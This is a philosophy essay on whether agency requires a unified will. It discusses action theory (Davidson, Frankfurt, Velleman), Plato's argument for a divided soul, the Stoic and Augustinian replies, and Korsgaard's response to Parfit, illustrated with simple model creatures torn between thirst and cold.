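# Whether Agency Requires a Unified Will

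## The question and the terms it needs

Philosophers of action study what it is for a being to do something, as opposed to having something happen to it. A being that does things is an agent. A motive is any state that inclines its bearer towards doing something, such as a desire, a drive, an emotion or a judgment of value. People and other animals are agents, and they usually have several motives at once, which often conflict. Some philosophers hold that a being acts only if it brings its motives together into one will. Others think of that unity as an ideal, a by-product of order among a person's drives, or a story people tell about themselves afterwards.

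Van Gils's *On How Practical Identities Form a Successful Guide for Practical Deliberation* (2019) describes a parent who has to choose between drinks with colleagues and getting home in time to put the children to bed. Suppose she hesitates at the office door for several minutes and then goes for the drink. Who, or what, did that? The obvious answer is that she did, but she still wanted to go home when she got to the bar. Perhaps her desire for company did it, and "she decided" just means that this desire was stronger that evening. Or perhaps a part of her weighs her options, and the action is hers because that part has the authority to settle such choices. Each answer sounds right for some evenings, but they can't all be right for the same one.

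### Actions and mere events

When somebody raises an arm, the arm goes up. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what is left over once we take that movement away from the action. Something must be left over, because an arm can also go up without anybody raising it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives the example of a sleeper whose arm goes up when somebody tickles them. Coughs, sneezes and blushes are similar. According to an older edition of the entry, a person does them in a thin sense but is usually passive throughout.

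A widely held answer, which Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson worked out in the 1950s and 1960s, relies on intention. One event can be described in many ways, and it is an action if the agent does it intentionally under at least one description. In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch, lights the room and so alerts a burglar he doesn't know is there. He flips the switch and lights the room intentionally, but alerts the burglar unintentionally. Alerting the burglar is still something he does, because it is the same event as flipping the switch. Likewise, the parent who goes for the drink disappoints her children, whether or not she had them in mind.

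Davidson also held that a desire, together with a belief about how to satisfy it, must cause a movement for the movement to be intentional. Larry goes to Gus the barber. He wants a haircut and would also like a cream soda, and he believes that Gus can supply both, but only the desire for a haircut causes him to go, so that is why he goes. Larry may have any number of other motives, including strong ones for staying at home, but his trip is still an action as long as the right desire and belief caused it. The theory doesn't require his other motives to agree with the one he acts on.

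But a movement isn't an action just because desire and belief caused it, as Davidson himself showed. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his hands slip open. His desire and belief caused the movement, but letting go wasn't something he did. Harry Frankfurt, an American philosopher, proposed in 1978 that we look at what happens during a movement instead of what came before it, because an agent guides his action as he performs it. A climber who lets go on purpose will adjust his fingers if the rope turns out to be sticky, but the unnerved climber won't.

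Guidance of this kind is common in nature. Frankfurt's example was a spider, which controls its legs as it crosses a table. The lecture *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders* quotes his conclusion that the contrast between acting and merely undergoing is the same for spiders as for people. If he is right, an animal can act without considering which of its motives it endorses.

### Minimal and full agency

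Minimal agency is the pursuit of goals by a being that need not reflect on them. Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, whose 2009 definition appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, count even bacteria as agents. They define an agent as a unified entity, distinct from its surroundings, that does something by itself in accord with a goal or norm. They take the most basic goal to be continued existence. They also require metabolism, which excludes artificial systems, but the wider sense of minimal agency drops that condition. On their definition, even the simplest agents have some unity, but only in the sense that each is one thing with a boundary. A being can have that kind of unity while its motives conflict.

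Simple animals may not need desires, if a desire involves some inner representation of its object. Kim Sterelny has argued that drives, which are more basic mechanisms, sometimes explain behaviour as well as desires do. Nietzsche's notion of a drive is richer than this and matters most in the dispute over unity. For him, a drive is a lasting disposition toward a particular kind of activity, and it affects how its bearer sees the situation.

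Full agency is action that the agent governs and that counts as the agent's own. Cases in which people disown what they do show why we need this notion. An addict injects heroin although she knows she would do better to resist. Someone who has hurt an old friend says that it was his resentment speaking, not him. J. David Velleman argued in 1992 that Davidson's theory fits both cases, and that this is a problem because the agent seems to play no part in them. He concluded that in full-blooded action some attitude must play the agent's role, and that it must be one the agent cannot step back from and disown. He proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons.

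This desire is an awkward candidate because, as a lecturer at the University of Notre Dame objects, Velleman needs it both to be present in every agent and to settle conflicts between motives. Every agent must have the desire to act for some reason or other, but that desire doesn't help in choosing between the children and the colleagues, since there are reasons on both sides. A desire to act for the best reasons could settle the choice, but someone can lose that desire and still be an agent. Michael Bratman, who approaches action through planning, looks for something that the agent *can* reconsider. On his view, a person has policies about which desires to treat as reasons, and these policies have the "authority to speak for the agent". A motive has agential authority when acting on it counts as the agent's own doing.

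Alfred Mele and Jennifer Hornsby think it is a mistake to search for a stand-in for the agent. Mele argues that no desire can be the agent, because agents deliberate and decide and desires do neither. On his view, the addict does take part in what she does, but defectively. In *Agency and Alienation*, Hornsby imagines a woman called Jane who gets a detailed account of the nerve signals behind a moving arm, with no mention of the organism in which they occur. Jane cannot find the event of someone's raising an arm in this account, because it leaves out the human being, the only thing that could raise one. Mele defends Davidson's causal account of action and Hornsby rejects it, but she notes that they agree that an agent is a human being who acts.

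That seems right, but it only establishes that the parent was the one who went to the bar. It leaves open whether she governed that action or was more like the addict, and many of the philosophers interested in unity are interested because of this question.

### What "unified" can mean

The word covers at least five conditions. The parent in the doorway could meet any of them and fail others.

- She has no conflict at all. Every motive she has on this evening points the same way.
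- Her motives conflict, but they stand in a ranking. Being a parent comes before being a colleague, say, and she knows it even while she looks longingly at the bar.
- One part of her governs. Her reason, or whatever has the office, hears the competing motives and rules on them, and its ruling is hers even when the losing motive is the louder one.
- Her choices do not undo one another. She doesn't order the drink, pay for it and then run for the train before it arrives. Philosophers and economists often use "coherence" for this.
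- She is one body, or one subject of experience. There is a single pair of legs, and it can't go to the bar and the station at once.

It is easy to slide from one of these to the next, most often from the ranking to the governing part. Van Gils uses Juliet to show that they differ. She can rank her love for Romeo above her membership of the Capulet family or the other way round. Either ranking would unify her, so needing a ranking doesn't help her choose one. Something else has to settle the choice, and whether that is a governing part is a further question. In *Self-constitution in the ethics of Plato and Kant*, Korsgaard (2008) contrasts two old pictures of the mind that differ on this question. On the "combat model", which she finds in Hume, reason and passion are separate forces struggling for control. On the "constitutional model", which she finds in Plato and Kant, they have different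 jobs, as a legislature and its citizens do, and an outcome can belong to the whole even though some citizens opposed it.

An agent can also have unity at a time (how far their motives fit together now) without unity over time (how far today's choices fit with tomorrow's), or the reverse. Someone who longs to emigrate on odd days and to stay on even days, with no doubts on either, is free of conflict at every moment but will never finish preparing to leave. The parent, by contrast, can give Thursday evenings to her colleagues and the rest to her children, feel drawn to the other commitment each night, and still run a sensible life.

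Ferrero (2022), in *The Structures of Temporally Extended Agents*, shows how little unity over time a being needs to get something done. In his example, a pigeon pecks one seed and then the next, caring only about the seed in front of it, with no idea of foraging as a long activity. The pecks still add up, because the bird persists from one to the next and lives later on what it ate earlier. Ferrero conjectures that most non-human organisms also lack any grasp of their activities as a whole.

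### Three claims about unity

Claims about how much unity matters come in three strengths. The strong claim is that all agency requires unity, and that without it there are only events in a body. The middle claim is that full agency requires unity, so a disunited being may act but does not govern its actions. The weak claim is that unity is a merit in an agent, like a good memory, but not a requirement.

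Korsgaard comes nearest to the strong claim, since she holds that a movement is an action only if it issues from the person as a whole, and she reads Plato as agreeing. Frankfurt is close to the middle claim. He holds that what distinguishes persons is their "second-order volitions", wants about which of their own desires should move them, and he thinks a person does best without unresolved conflict among these. Bratman's view is similar, but with plans and policies in place of higher-order wants. Nietzsche is harder to place. On the standard reading, which Katsafanas describes in *Nietzsche and Kant on the Will*, he traces actions to a chaotic mix of largely non-conscious desires and drives, but he admires people whose drives are firmly ranked. Daniel Dennett, who considers the single self a useful fiction, could accept the weak claim and not much more.

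These placements are rough, because a philosopher can make a strong claim about one kind of unity and a weak claim about another. Van Gils points out that Korsgaard asks people to harmonize the roles they identify with only "when we can", and he takes her, like Frankfurt, to treat such harmony as an ideal and not a requirement. He doubts that it is always an ideal. He thinks a woman who is both a Christian and a revolutionary may do better to find ways of expressing both commitments than to rank them.

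Combining the three strengths with the five senses gives fifteen possible theses, some of which we can set aside immediately. The example of the parent in the doorway shows that it is not believable that any agency at all requires freedom from conflict. The thesis that any agency at all requires one body or subject is close to trivial for animals, though not for a committee. The theses worth considering lie between these two.

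### Four creatures to test the claims on

Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, warns that philosophers who start from human intentional action have trouble giving a positive account of simpler kinds, so it helps to have some simple cases. In the cases used here, four animals each live alone on a strip of ten positions numbered 0 to 9. An animal can drink only at 0 and get warm only at 9. Its thirst equals its position, and its cold equals 9 minus its position, so an animal at 3 has thirst 3 and cold 6. (Real thirst also grows with time, but leaving that out keeps the arithmetic short.) The two needs always sum to 9, so every step that relieves one worsens the other by the same amount. All four animals are therefore in conflict everywhere except at the two ends, where one need falls to 0.

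At each step, the first creature moves toward whatever meets its stronger need. It starts at 0, where cold is 9 and thirst is 0, so it heads for the warmth until it reaches 5. There thirst is 5 and cold is 4, so it turns back. At 4, cold is 5 and thirst is 4, so it turns again. It moves between 4 and 5 forever and never reaches water or warmth, though each step is a sensible response to its stronger need at that moment.

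The second has the same needs and differs only in that, once a need sets it walking, it keeps walking until that need is 0. It takes nine steps to cross from the water to the warmth and nine to come back. Nothing in it ranks water above warmth or plans for the next trip.

The third creature trades water against warmth at a fixed rate. Suppose one unit of thirst is as bad for it as two units of cold. Its total discomfort at position *p* is then 2*p* + (9 − *p*) = 9 + *p*, which is lowest at 0, so it walks to the water and stays there with its cold at 9. If the rate favoured warmth, it would settle at position 9. If the two needs counted equally, its total discomfort would be 9 everywhere and it would have no reason to move. Its choices never undo one another, but it goes without one of the two things it needs.

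The fourth follows a 24-step schedule in which it rests at the water for three steps, walks for nine, rests in the warmth for three, and walks back for nine. It reconsiders the schedule only for good reason.

| Creature | Rule | What it does in the long run | Drinks? | Gets warm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Follow the stronger need at each step | Shuttles between 4 and 5 | No | No |
| Second | Finish each trip before switching | Walks end to end, 18 steps a round | Yes | Yes |
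| Third | Trade at a fixed rate, thirst counting double | Stays at 0 | Yes | No |
| Fourth | Keep to a schedule unless there is good reason to change | Walks and rests, 24 steps a round | Yes | Yes |

John Locke thought that self-consciousness gives an agent the power to hold its desires in check while it considers them. *Nietzsche's Account of Self-Conscious Agency* (Katsafanas 2016) associates with Locke the view that creatures without that power go wherever their strongest desire pushes them. The first creature fits this description, but the second does not, even though it is no more reflective. When it passes 5 on its way to the warmth, its thirst is already the greater need, yet it keeps walking out of mere persistence.

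The second and fourth creatures behave alike until something goes wrong. If a predator appears at position 7 while each is heading for the warmth, the second stops at 6 with its cold at 3. Because its cold has not reached 0, it stays there, neither drinking nor getting warm, until the predator leaves. The fourth passes 5 just as steadily, because a need that is one point stronger is not a good reason to give up its schedule. But a predator is a good reason, so the fourth turns back for the water and tries the warmth again on the next round.

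## Plato's argument from inner conflict to a divided soul

All four creatures have needs that pull in opposite directions, but we could describe each as one animal with two needs and a rule, without dividing its mind. Plato thought that a certain kind of conflict does reveal a division. In the *Republic*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC, Socrates and his companions design a good city with three classes: rulers who deliberate, soldiers who help them, and people who make goods and money. They agree that justice in the city consists in each class doing its own work. Socrates wants to define a just person in the same way, so he has to find out whether the soul, meaning whatever in us thinks, feels and wants, has three matching parts. He asks Glaucon, one of the companions, whether we learn with one part of ourselves, get angry with another and crave food and sex with a third, or do each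 of these things with the whole soul.

### From thirst to two parts

Socrates starts from what scholars call the principle of opposites, the claim that nothing can do or undergo opposites at the same time, in the same respect and in relation to the same thing. If something seems to, it must be more than one thing.

Socrates then deals with two apparent counterexamples. A man can stand still while he moves his hands and head, but this only means that part of him is at rest and part is moving. A spinning top is harder, because the whole top spins and yet it stays in one place. Socrates answers that, as long as the top doesn't tilt, it stands still with respect to its axis and moves with respect to its circumference. The cases differ somewhat, because the man's hands are pieces of him, while an axis is just a line we use to describe the top. If the soul is like the top, its "parts" may be no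 more than respects in which we can describe it.

Next, Socrates lists some opposites in the mind, such as assenting and dissenting, or drawing a thing toward oneself and pushing it away. Thirst draws the soul toward drink. He insists that thirst as such is a desire for drink, not for hot, cold or good drink. This matters because someone might object that everybody desires good things, so thirst must be a desire for good drink. Then a man who learned that the drink would harm him might stop wanting it, and there would be no conflict to explain.

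But some thirsty people do refuse to drink. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Nothing does or undergoes opposites at the same time, in the same respect and in relation to the same thing.
2. Wanting a thing and refusing it are opposites.
3. A thirsty man who refuses a drink wants it and refuses it at the same time.
4. So he wants it with one part of his soul and refuses it with another.

This argument distinguishes two parts of the soul but doesn't identify them. Socrates does that by asking where each motive comes from. The refusal to drink comes from calculation, and the pull toward the drink comes from "affections and diseases". He calls the part that calculates "reason" and the part that hungers, thirsts and lusts "appetite".

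### Anger as a third part

Socrates argues for a third part of the soul with the story of Leontius, who is walking up to Athens from its port when he notices corpses lying at the place of execution. He wants to look at them, but the idea also repels him. He struggles and covers his face until the desire overpowers him. Then he runs up to the bodies with his eyes wide open and tells his eyes to take their fill of the fine spectacle. Socrates concludes that anger can fight against desire. The part with which we get angry, usually translated as "spirit", therefore can't belong to appetite, although Glaucon had just guessed that it did.

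Spirit might still be a form of reason. Glaucon objects that children are full of anger from birth but acquire reason late, if ever. Socrates agrees and adds that animals get angry too. He also cites Homer's Odysseus, who strikes his breast and rebukes his heart. Singpurwalla explains in *Why Spirit Is the Natural Ally of Reason* that Odysseus has come home to find men courting his wife and his maids sleeping with them. He wants to retaliate immediately but judges that he had better wait. Only the case of Odysseus relies on the principle of opposites. The argument from children relies instead on the idea that two things are distinct if one can occur without the other.

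Plato's case for spirit is the least secure of the three. He makes spirit the source of infants' rages, indignation at injustice, and the love of victory and honour, a wide range of motives for one part. Singpurwalla reports that W. F. R. Hardie thought "spirit" had two senses, one indistinguishable from reason and the other from appetite. Most recent interpreters say that a concern for self-worth unites these motives, and that people satisfy it by living up to ideals they have absorbed from their society. Singpurwalla objects that this doesn't explain why Socrates calls spirit reason's natural ally. On her view, the ideal is to live up to one's own rational view of how to be, despite temptation. This fits Leontius well, but Odysseus seems harder to explain, since his anger opposes his own rational view.

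### Are wanting and refusing really opposites?

In 1966 Alasdair MacIntyre objected to the case of the thirsty man. He argued that a person can have both a desire to drink and a desire not to drink, even though no one can satisfy both.

Barry and Nally, in *Two Kinds of Mental Conflict in Republic IV*, pose a dilemma for Plato's argument. An undivided thing that both moved and stood still would be moving and not moving, which is a contradiction. If the thirsty man's two desires are opposites in this sense, Plato still has to show that merely having both would be contradictory in an undivided soul. If they are opposites only in the sense that nobody could satisfy both, the principle of opposites doesn't apply to him and the argument is invalid.

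Some interpreters defend the argument by taking Plato's talk of pushing and pulling literally. On this reading, the thirsty man stands in opposite relations to the drink, whatever the content of his desires. Barry and Nally reply that opposite forces can act on a single undivided body without contradiction. If I push a body while you pull it back equally hard, it stays put. So this reading makes the principle of opposites seem false, although Socrates takes it to be obvious.

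Their own solution relies on dispositions. To want something is, among other things, to be disposed to get it when the opportunity arises. Suppose the thirsty man wants both to drink and to abstain. He will then drink if he can, and abstain if he can. If he has the opportunity to do either, he will both drink and not drink. This contradiction comes from having the desires, not just from trying to satisfy them.

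As R. F. Stalley pointed out, this is too simple, since a stronger desire can stop a weaker one from having its effect. An addict can want to be sober, have every opportunity, and still fail. Barry and Nally therefore add the condition "other things being equal". But when two desires compete, other things are not equal, so the contradiction seems to disappear. They try to recover it by arguing that we can conceive of a soul that is thirsty and nothing more. The desire not to drink is then something additional to that soul, just as bad weather is to a man who wants to run a marathon. If we set aside outside interference, the thirsty soul drinks. The same reasoning applies to a soul that wants not to drink, so an undivided soul with both desires would have to both drink and not drink.

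But the two desires are supposed to belong to the same undivided soul. If they do, neither is outside interference, and treating them as interference comes close to assuming the division Plato wants to prove. Barry and Nally admit that they haven't defended the step from "we can conceive of these capacities separately" to "they are separate".

The first creature from the previous section makes the difficulty clearer. At position 4 it would walk to the water if it were only thirsty, and to the warmth if it were only cold. It has both dispositions, but it compares its two needs and goes toward the warmth because its need for warmth is slightly greater. We could call its needs "parts", but then anything that responds to two considerations would have parts, and Plato wants parts that can rule one another.

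### How many parts?

Even if the argument shows that the soul has parts, it may produce too many of them. McAleer (2020), in *Plato's Republic*, considers someone who is both very hungry and very tired. He says that this person has many desires but not a divided soul, because the soul divides only when someone declines, for a reason, to act on a desire. This limits the number of parts, but the principle of opposites doesn't include that condition.

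The principle already contains a better restriction, in the words "in relation to the same thing". The parent at the office door wants to have drinks with her colleagues and to put her children to bed. These desires have different objects and compete only because she can't satisfy both on one evening. The thirsty man, by contrast, has opposite attitudes to the same drink.

This restriction also gives Plato an answer to an argument Augustine made against the Manichaeans in *The Confessions of St. Augustin* (around 400). The Manichaeans, whose religion Augustine had once followed, explained inner conflict by saying that each person contains a good mind and an evil one. Augustine replies that if every conflicting will needs its own nature, there will be far more than two. A man may hesitate between killing by poison and killing by the sword. He may also be torn between going to the circus, going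 to the theatre, robbing a house and committing adultery, and so have four wills at once. Good wills can compete too, as when someone can't decide whether to read scripture or sing a psalm. The objection damages the Manichaean view, but Plato can reply that these are choices between different things.

He can't say this about every case, though. Suppose a thirsty man is drawn to a cup of water and repelled by its smell. These opposite attitudes to the same water both seem to come from appetite, so appetite itself must have parts. We could reply that he wants the water *as* wet and rejects it *as* foul, so his attitudes have different objects. But then the original thirsty man wants the drink as a drink and refuses it as unhealthy, and his soul needn't have parts either. Bobonich concedes in *Agency in Plato's Republic* that no interpretation avoids the danger of splitting the soul further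 in every case.

So Plato divides the soul into three parts because of the kinds of motive he thinks matter most, and probably because he had already divided the city into three classes. The principle of opposites doesn't determine the number.

### Small agents or aspects of one

Scholars also dispute what the parts are. Bobonich thinks appetite is much like an agent. Plato calls it money-loving because money is the easiest way to satisfy its other desires, which suggests that appetite can see one thing as a means to another. Bobonich also gives the example of ex-smokers who work out an elaborate plan for getting cigarettes and feel the tug to carry it out, while judging all along that they shouldn't smoke. If the desire to take the first step belonged to reason, reason would be divided against itself, so the desire must belong to appetite.

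Hendrik Lorenz denies that appetite can reason about means, since Plato calls it unreasoning. He suggests that appetite draws on a remembered sequence, such as going to the shop, buying a pack and smoking, and that the only desire it adds is the desire to smoke. Bobonich replies that people also take means they have never tried before. If the shop is about to close and walking would take too long, a smoker may think of driving there, with no memory of having done so. Bobonich also points out that Plato criticises the money-loving man for holding down his bad desires by force and fear instead of persuading them, which would be pointless if nobody could persuade a desire.

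The more appetite resembles a person, the less it helps to explain persons. McAleer worries about a regress: if a soul consists of three little persons, each of them will have a soul consisting of three more, and so on. The regress isn't inevitable, because the parts could be simpler than the whole. For example, an appetite that can plan needn't have a conscience. But if appetite has beliefs, plans and conflicts of its own, we have to ask what makes it one thing, which is the same question we had about the whole soul. McAleer considers treating the agreement between the parts as a metaphor. This avoids the regress but leaves it unclear how appetite could agree that reason should rule, as Plato requires in a moderate person. Nietzsche's drives raise a similar problem.

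The argument from thirst doesn't settle whether the soul's parts are separate agents. Plato's example of a man who stands still while moving his hands suggests separate pieces, and his example of a spinning top suggests aspects of one thing, but in neither does the part that moves have beliefs or plans. Bobonich, who argues that the soul's parts are agents, relies mostly on later books of the *Republic*.

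### One mind that wavers

The Stoics, whose school began about a century after Plato wrote the *Republic*, described the same conflicts without dividing the soul. They held that anger, fear and desire are mistaken judgments of the whole reasoning mind. On their account, a torn man's single mind switches between wanting a thing and refusing it, so quickly that he doesn't notice the change. They could accept the principle of opposites because they denied that the thirsty man wants to drink and refuses to at the same time.

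The first creature is a good model of what they had in mind. It has one direction at every step, and it turns back at 4 and again at 5. Someone watching a speeded-up film of it might well think it was trying to go both ways at once.

The Stoics held that inner conflict is a single mind switching rapidly between judgments. Platonist critics answered that nobody perceives any such change in himself, since a lover who reasons that he must restrain his love doesn't stop loving while he reasons. They compared the Stoic view to saying that a hunter and the beast he fights are one body, which is now the hunter and now the beast. The appeal to perception isn't very strong, since the Stoics had already said that the change is too fast to perceive. A better argument is that purely intellectual disagreement is painless. Philosophers, including the Stoic Chrysippus, have given up old doctrines without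 distress. If inner conflict were just a change of judgment, it should be painless too, and it usually isn't. This shows that a passion differs from a calm judgment, but not that the two belong to different parts of the soul. Leontius is a harder case for the Stoics, since he curses his eyes while he is using them. They would have to say that his mind is still switching as he runs to look at the corpses.

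Augustine accepts that the conflict is simultaneous but insists there is only one mind. When he hesitated over whether to devote himself to God, he says, it was he who willed and he who was unwilling. He is puzzled that the mind can move the hand with a command but meets resistance when it commands itself. He reasons that the mind wouldn't give the command unless it willed what it commands to some extent, and wouldn't need to give it if it willed this entirely. So the mind is partly willing and partly unwilling, and it has two wills only in the sense that neither is complete.

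Augustine says he is partly willing and partly unwilling, and Plato could ask which part is willing. Augustine might answer that "partly" refers to degree, just as water can be partly warm without having a warm region and a cold one. But lukewarm water is not being heated and chilled at the same time, whereas Augustine describes himself as torn. His view has a different advantage concerning responsibility. The Manichaeans could blame an evil nature within them for what they did, but Augustine has to accept responsibility for both wills because both are his.

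### Davidson's partition

Donald Davidson revived the idea of a divided mind to explain irrational action. *Paradoxes of Irrationality* (Davidson, 1982) borrows an example from Freud. A man walking in a park trips on a branch and throws it into a hedge so that nobody else will trip on it. On the tram home he realises that it may stick out of the hedge and still be a danger, so he gets off, goes back and returns the branch to the path. He has a reason for everything he does so far. Now suppose he also judges that, all things considered, the trip back isn't worth the time and trouble, and he goes anyway.

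Davidson rejects two ways of explaining this. One is to deny that it can happen, because nobody intentionally does what he thinks is worse. Davidson calls this the Plato Principle, since Plato attributes the view to Socrates. Bobonich argues that Plato himself gives it up in the *Republic*, with Leontius as the main evidence. The other explanation is that an alien force overwhelms the will. Davidson calls this the Medea Principle, after the mother in Greek tragedy who begs her own hand not to kill her children. But the man's return to the park is plainly intentional, and it wouldn't be if an alien force had overwhelmed his will.

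Davidson thinks the man's desire to move the branch plays two roles. First, it is one of the considerations he weighs, and the others outweigh it. Then it causes him to ignore his own principle that he should act on his best judgment. The desire is a reason for moving the branch but not a reason against the principle, so in its second role it causes something without being a reason for it. This often happens between two people. If I grow a beautiful flower to lure you into my garden, my wish for you to come in causes you to do so, but it isn't your reason for coming. Davidson proposes that something similar happens inside one person. On his view, a mind has partly independent divisions, each fairly consistent within itself, and the boundary between them lies where one mental state causes another without being a reason for it. The divisions can overlap, and he says they needn't contain little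 agents.

Davidson divides the mind very differently from Plato. He does not take conflict between motives as evidence of division, because a person has to bring the competing motives together in one part of the mind to judge which course is better, all things considered. The thirsty man who refuses to drink has done this and acted on the result, so explaining his behavior requires no partition. Explaining Leontius's behavior does require one if he ran to the corpses against his own judgment.

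*Does Freudian Theory Resolve "The Paradoxes of Irrationality"?* finds a tension between Davidson's denial that there are little agents in the mind and his earlier statement that parts of the mind are "in important respects like people". Davidson can fairly answer that the parts resemble people only in having beliefs and desires that combine to produce effects. A more serious objection, from John Heil, is that even if a divided mind would explain irrationality, there may be other explanations that don't need one. Amen sets out this objection and tries to answer it in *Davidson on Irrationality and Division*. The objection has some force, because Davidson's account of the branch is intelligible before he mentions any divisions. In that account, a person judges that the reasons against acting on a desire are stronger, but acts on it anyway. Davidson says that his analysis up to that point is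 more descriptive than explanatory, but it isn't obvious how much the divisions add.

He also argues that there is a limit to how divided a mind can be. We work out what people believe and want by assuming that they are mostly consistent and mostly right. We can make sense of a few contradictions against that background, but if there are too many, we lose our grounds for saying that the person has any particular beliefs or desires, and so for calling him irrational. On this view, a mind must have some unity for anyone to be able to interpret it, but it can still contain a good deal of conflict.

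### Acting with a divided soul

Plato's thirsty man declines the drink while he is still thirsty, and we would not say that his refusal merely happened to him. If Plato is right about him, a being with a divided soul can act, and the division helps explain what he does. The example therefore counts against the strong claim that all agency requires unity, if "unity" means freedom from conflict or having a soul without parts.

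The argument from inner conflict leaves open whether action requires one part to govern. In Plato's description, something in the thirsty man "masters" the thing that bids him drink, but the desire to look masters Leontius in much the same way. Bobonich thinks Plato's description of the thirsty man suggests that the strongest desire always wins. He finds this troubling because the person then seems to make no choice that determines what she does. He argues that Plato returned to the problem in a later dialogue, the *Laws*, where a person seems able to intervene in the contest.

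The principle of opposites can't explain why a victory for reason should count as the person's own doing and a victory for appetite as a defeat. For that, Socrates adds the premise that reason should rule because it is wise and looks ahead for the whole soul. This is a good argument that people are better off when reason rules, but it doesn't settle whether they act only when reason rules. Leontius ran to the corpses knowing what he was doing and hating it, which makes him a natural example for the middle claim, that a disunited being may act but doesn't govern its actions.

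Socrates says we shouldn't describe an archer's hands as pushing the bow away and drawing it in at the same time, because one hand pushes and the other draws. He uses the archer only to illustrate the principle of opposites, but the archer needs both movements to shoot. These opposed movements serve one aim, whereas thirst and the refusal to drink have no aim in common. Plato's account of the just soul is meant to supply a common aim. Korsgaard bases her stronger claim about action on that account and on Plato's remark that even a band of robbers needs some justice among its members to get anything done.

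## Korsgaard: action as the work of a united self

Plato's remark about robbers comes from the first book of the *Republic*. Thrasymachus, a teacher of rhetoric, has claimed that injustice makes people strong. Socrates asks him whether a city, an army or a band of robbers could achieve anything if its members wronged one another. Thrasymachus admits that they couldn't, because they would hate and fight each other. Socrates claims that injustice has the same effect inside one person, because it sets him at odds with himself. On this view a thoroughly unjust man would do nothing, and unjust people who do act must have some justice left in them.

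Socrates hasn't yet divided the soul at this stage, so it isn't clear who inside the man could wrong whom. In the fourth book, he divides it into three parts and says that a just person tunes them to one another like the notes of a scale and becomes one instead of many. The just person acts only after doing this, and calls an action just if it preserves the harmony.

Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher who draws mainly on Kant, began an early argument about unity with the fact that a person's motives share one body. Robbers who fall out can go their separate ways because each has his own body, but a person's conflicting motives cannot.

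### Parfit's challenge

She was replying to the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who denied in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that any deep fact makes someone the same person from one year to the next. Anomaly (2008), in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, presents the case for this through Parfit's example of a teletransporter. The machine scans a traveller's body and brain and builds an exact replica somewhere else out of new matter. If it destroys the original, many people would say that she has travelled, because the replica has all her memories, beliefs and plans. But if the machine leaves the original alive, there are two people with the same memories and plans, and they can't both be the one person who stepped inside.

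Parfit concluded that "Relation R", rather than identity, is what matters in survival. Relation R combines psychological connectedness and continuity. Two stages of a life are *connected* when direct links hold between them, as when someone remembers an experience or carries out an intention she formed earlier. They are *continuous* when overlapping chains of many such links join them. A woman of eighty may remember little of being ten, but she remembers being seventy, at seventy she remembered being sixty, and so on. Anomaly writes the theory as PI = R + U, meaning that personal identity is Relation R plus uniqueness, the condition that only one later person stands in this relation to the earlier one.

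Parfit thought that because connections can be many or few, they could affect how people regard their own futures. He discussed an "Extreme Claim", that without a deep fact of identity nobody has any reason for special concern about her own future. He preferred a "Moderate Claim", that Relation R can supply such a reason. So a person may reasonably, but need not, care less about a distant future with few connections to her present.

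### One body and one life

In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), Korsgaard responds to Parfit by granting his metaphysics for the sake of argument and asking what makes someone one person *now*. A person may be sitting in a chair, tapping a foot and feeling thirsty, and she also has loves, ambitions and vices. If no inner owner holds these together, explaining what makes them one person's today is as hard as explaining what makes her the same person next year. Korsgaard gives a practical answer to both questions.

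At any one time, a person has a single body to act with. Surgeons can disconnect the two halves of a brain, and Korsgaard imagines the halves disagreeing about what to do and sending contradictory orders to the limbs. Neither half would get its way until they agreed. She adds Aristotle's argument that whatever starts an animal moving must be one thing, because animals do move. However many things a person wants to do, they end up doing one and not another.

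A person also has to see herself as unified when she deliberates. Even if her strongest desire always wins in fact, she doesn't make up her mind by waiting to see which desire will win. She thinks of herself as "something over and above" all her desires that chooses among them for reasons. She may count a desire's strength as a reason, but that differs from letting the strongest desire win. So she needs a principle, or at least a way of choosing, that she regards as her own.

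The argument from the body establishes less than it seems to. If two halves of a brain disagree, one could overpower the other, and the body would then do one thing without any agreement between them. The first creature has one body and moves in one direction at a time, so it already has all the unity that having a body requires, and it still gets nowhere. One body can also often do two things at once. The parent in the bar, for example, could read her children a story over the phone.

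The argument from deliberation supports a richer kind of unity, but only for beings that deliberate. As Korsgaard accepts, it also concerns how they must regard themselves. She doesn't claim that looking inside a person would reveal the thing that chooses.

Korsgaard extends the argument over time by pointing to what people choose to do. The body's persistence is not enough, because a lasting body could house a series of different agents. But careers, friendships and family life take years, and even a habit like exercising for one's health makes sense only for someone who expects to enjoy the benefit. Korsgaard reverses the usual view that we lead one life because we are one person: "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead."

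Korsgaard briefly considers the idea that successive agents in one body need each other's cooperation, but then calls it misleading because it assumes that the present agent already has a full set of reasons before taking any interest in later agents. In her view, even a trivial choice extends some way into the future. A woman raising children, for example, can't say what she is doing this evening without referring to future years.

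Parfit compared a person to a nation, which is just its citizens living together on a territory. Korsgaard compares a person to a state instead. Citizens become a state by adopting a way of settling conflicts and making decisions, without creating any further entity. On this view agents can be of different sizes, including groups that decide and act as one. She also considers Thomas Nagel's "series-person", who lives in a society that replicates everyone over thirty in new matter once a year. She counts the series-person as one person because it could carry on its projects and friendships. She doesn't count a set of copies that exist side by side as one person, because they wouldn't necessarily lead a common life. For Korsgaard, the human body is the basic agent only because, with present technology, it is the unit that acts.

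Her account also changes which psychological links matter most. A belief that someone acquired in childhood and never examined connects her to her past less closely than one she has worked out or endorsed. A man who takes medication because he wants to be braver remains himself even if he changes a great deal, but he may not if a surgeon makes the same change without his involvement.

### How far practical unity goes

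Anomaly argues that Korsgaard's premises support a unity too short for her conclusion. A friendship can last a few months and a rewarding project a few weeks. These require an agent who continues for that long, but they don't show that one agent lasts a whole lifetime. Parfit can accept all of this. He thought talk of "successive selves" suitable only where a sharp break divides a life. Korsgaard's argument therefore counts against the view that an ordinary person is a long series of short-lived selves, which Parfit didn't hold.

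I think Anomaly is right about this, and his point implies that agency in general requires no fixed amount of unity over time. How much a being needs depends on what it is doing. Ferrero's pigeon has to persist long enough to peck the next seed, the second creature has to keep walking for nine steps, and the parent has to keep caring about her children for a couple of decades.

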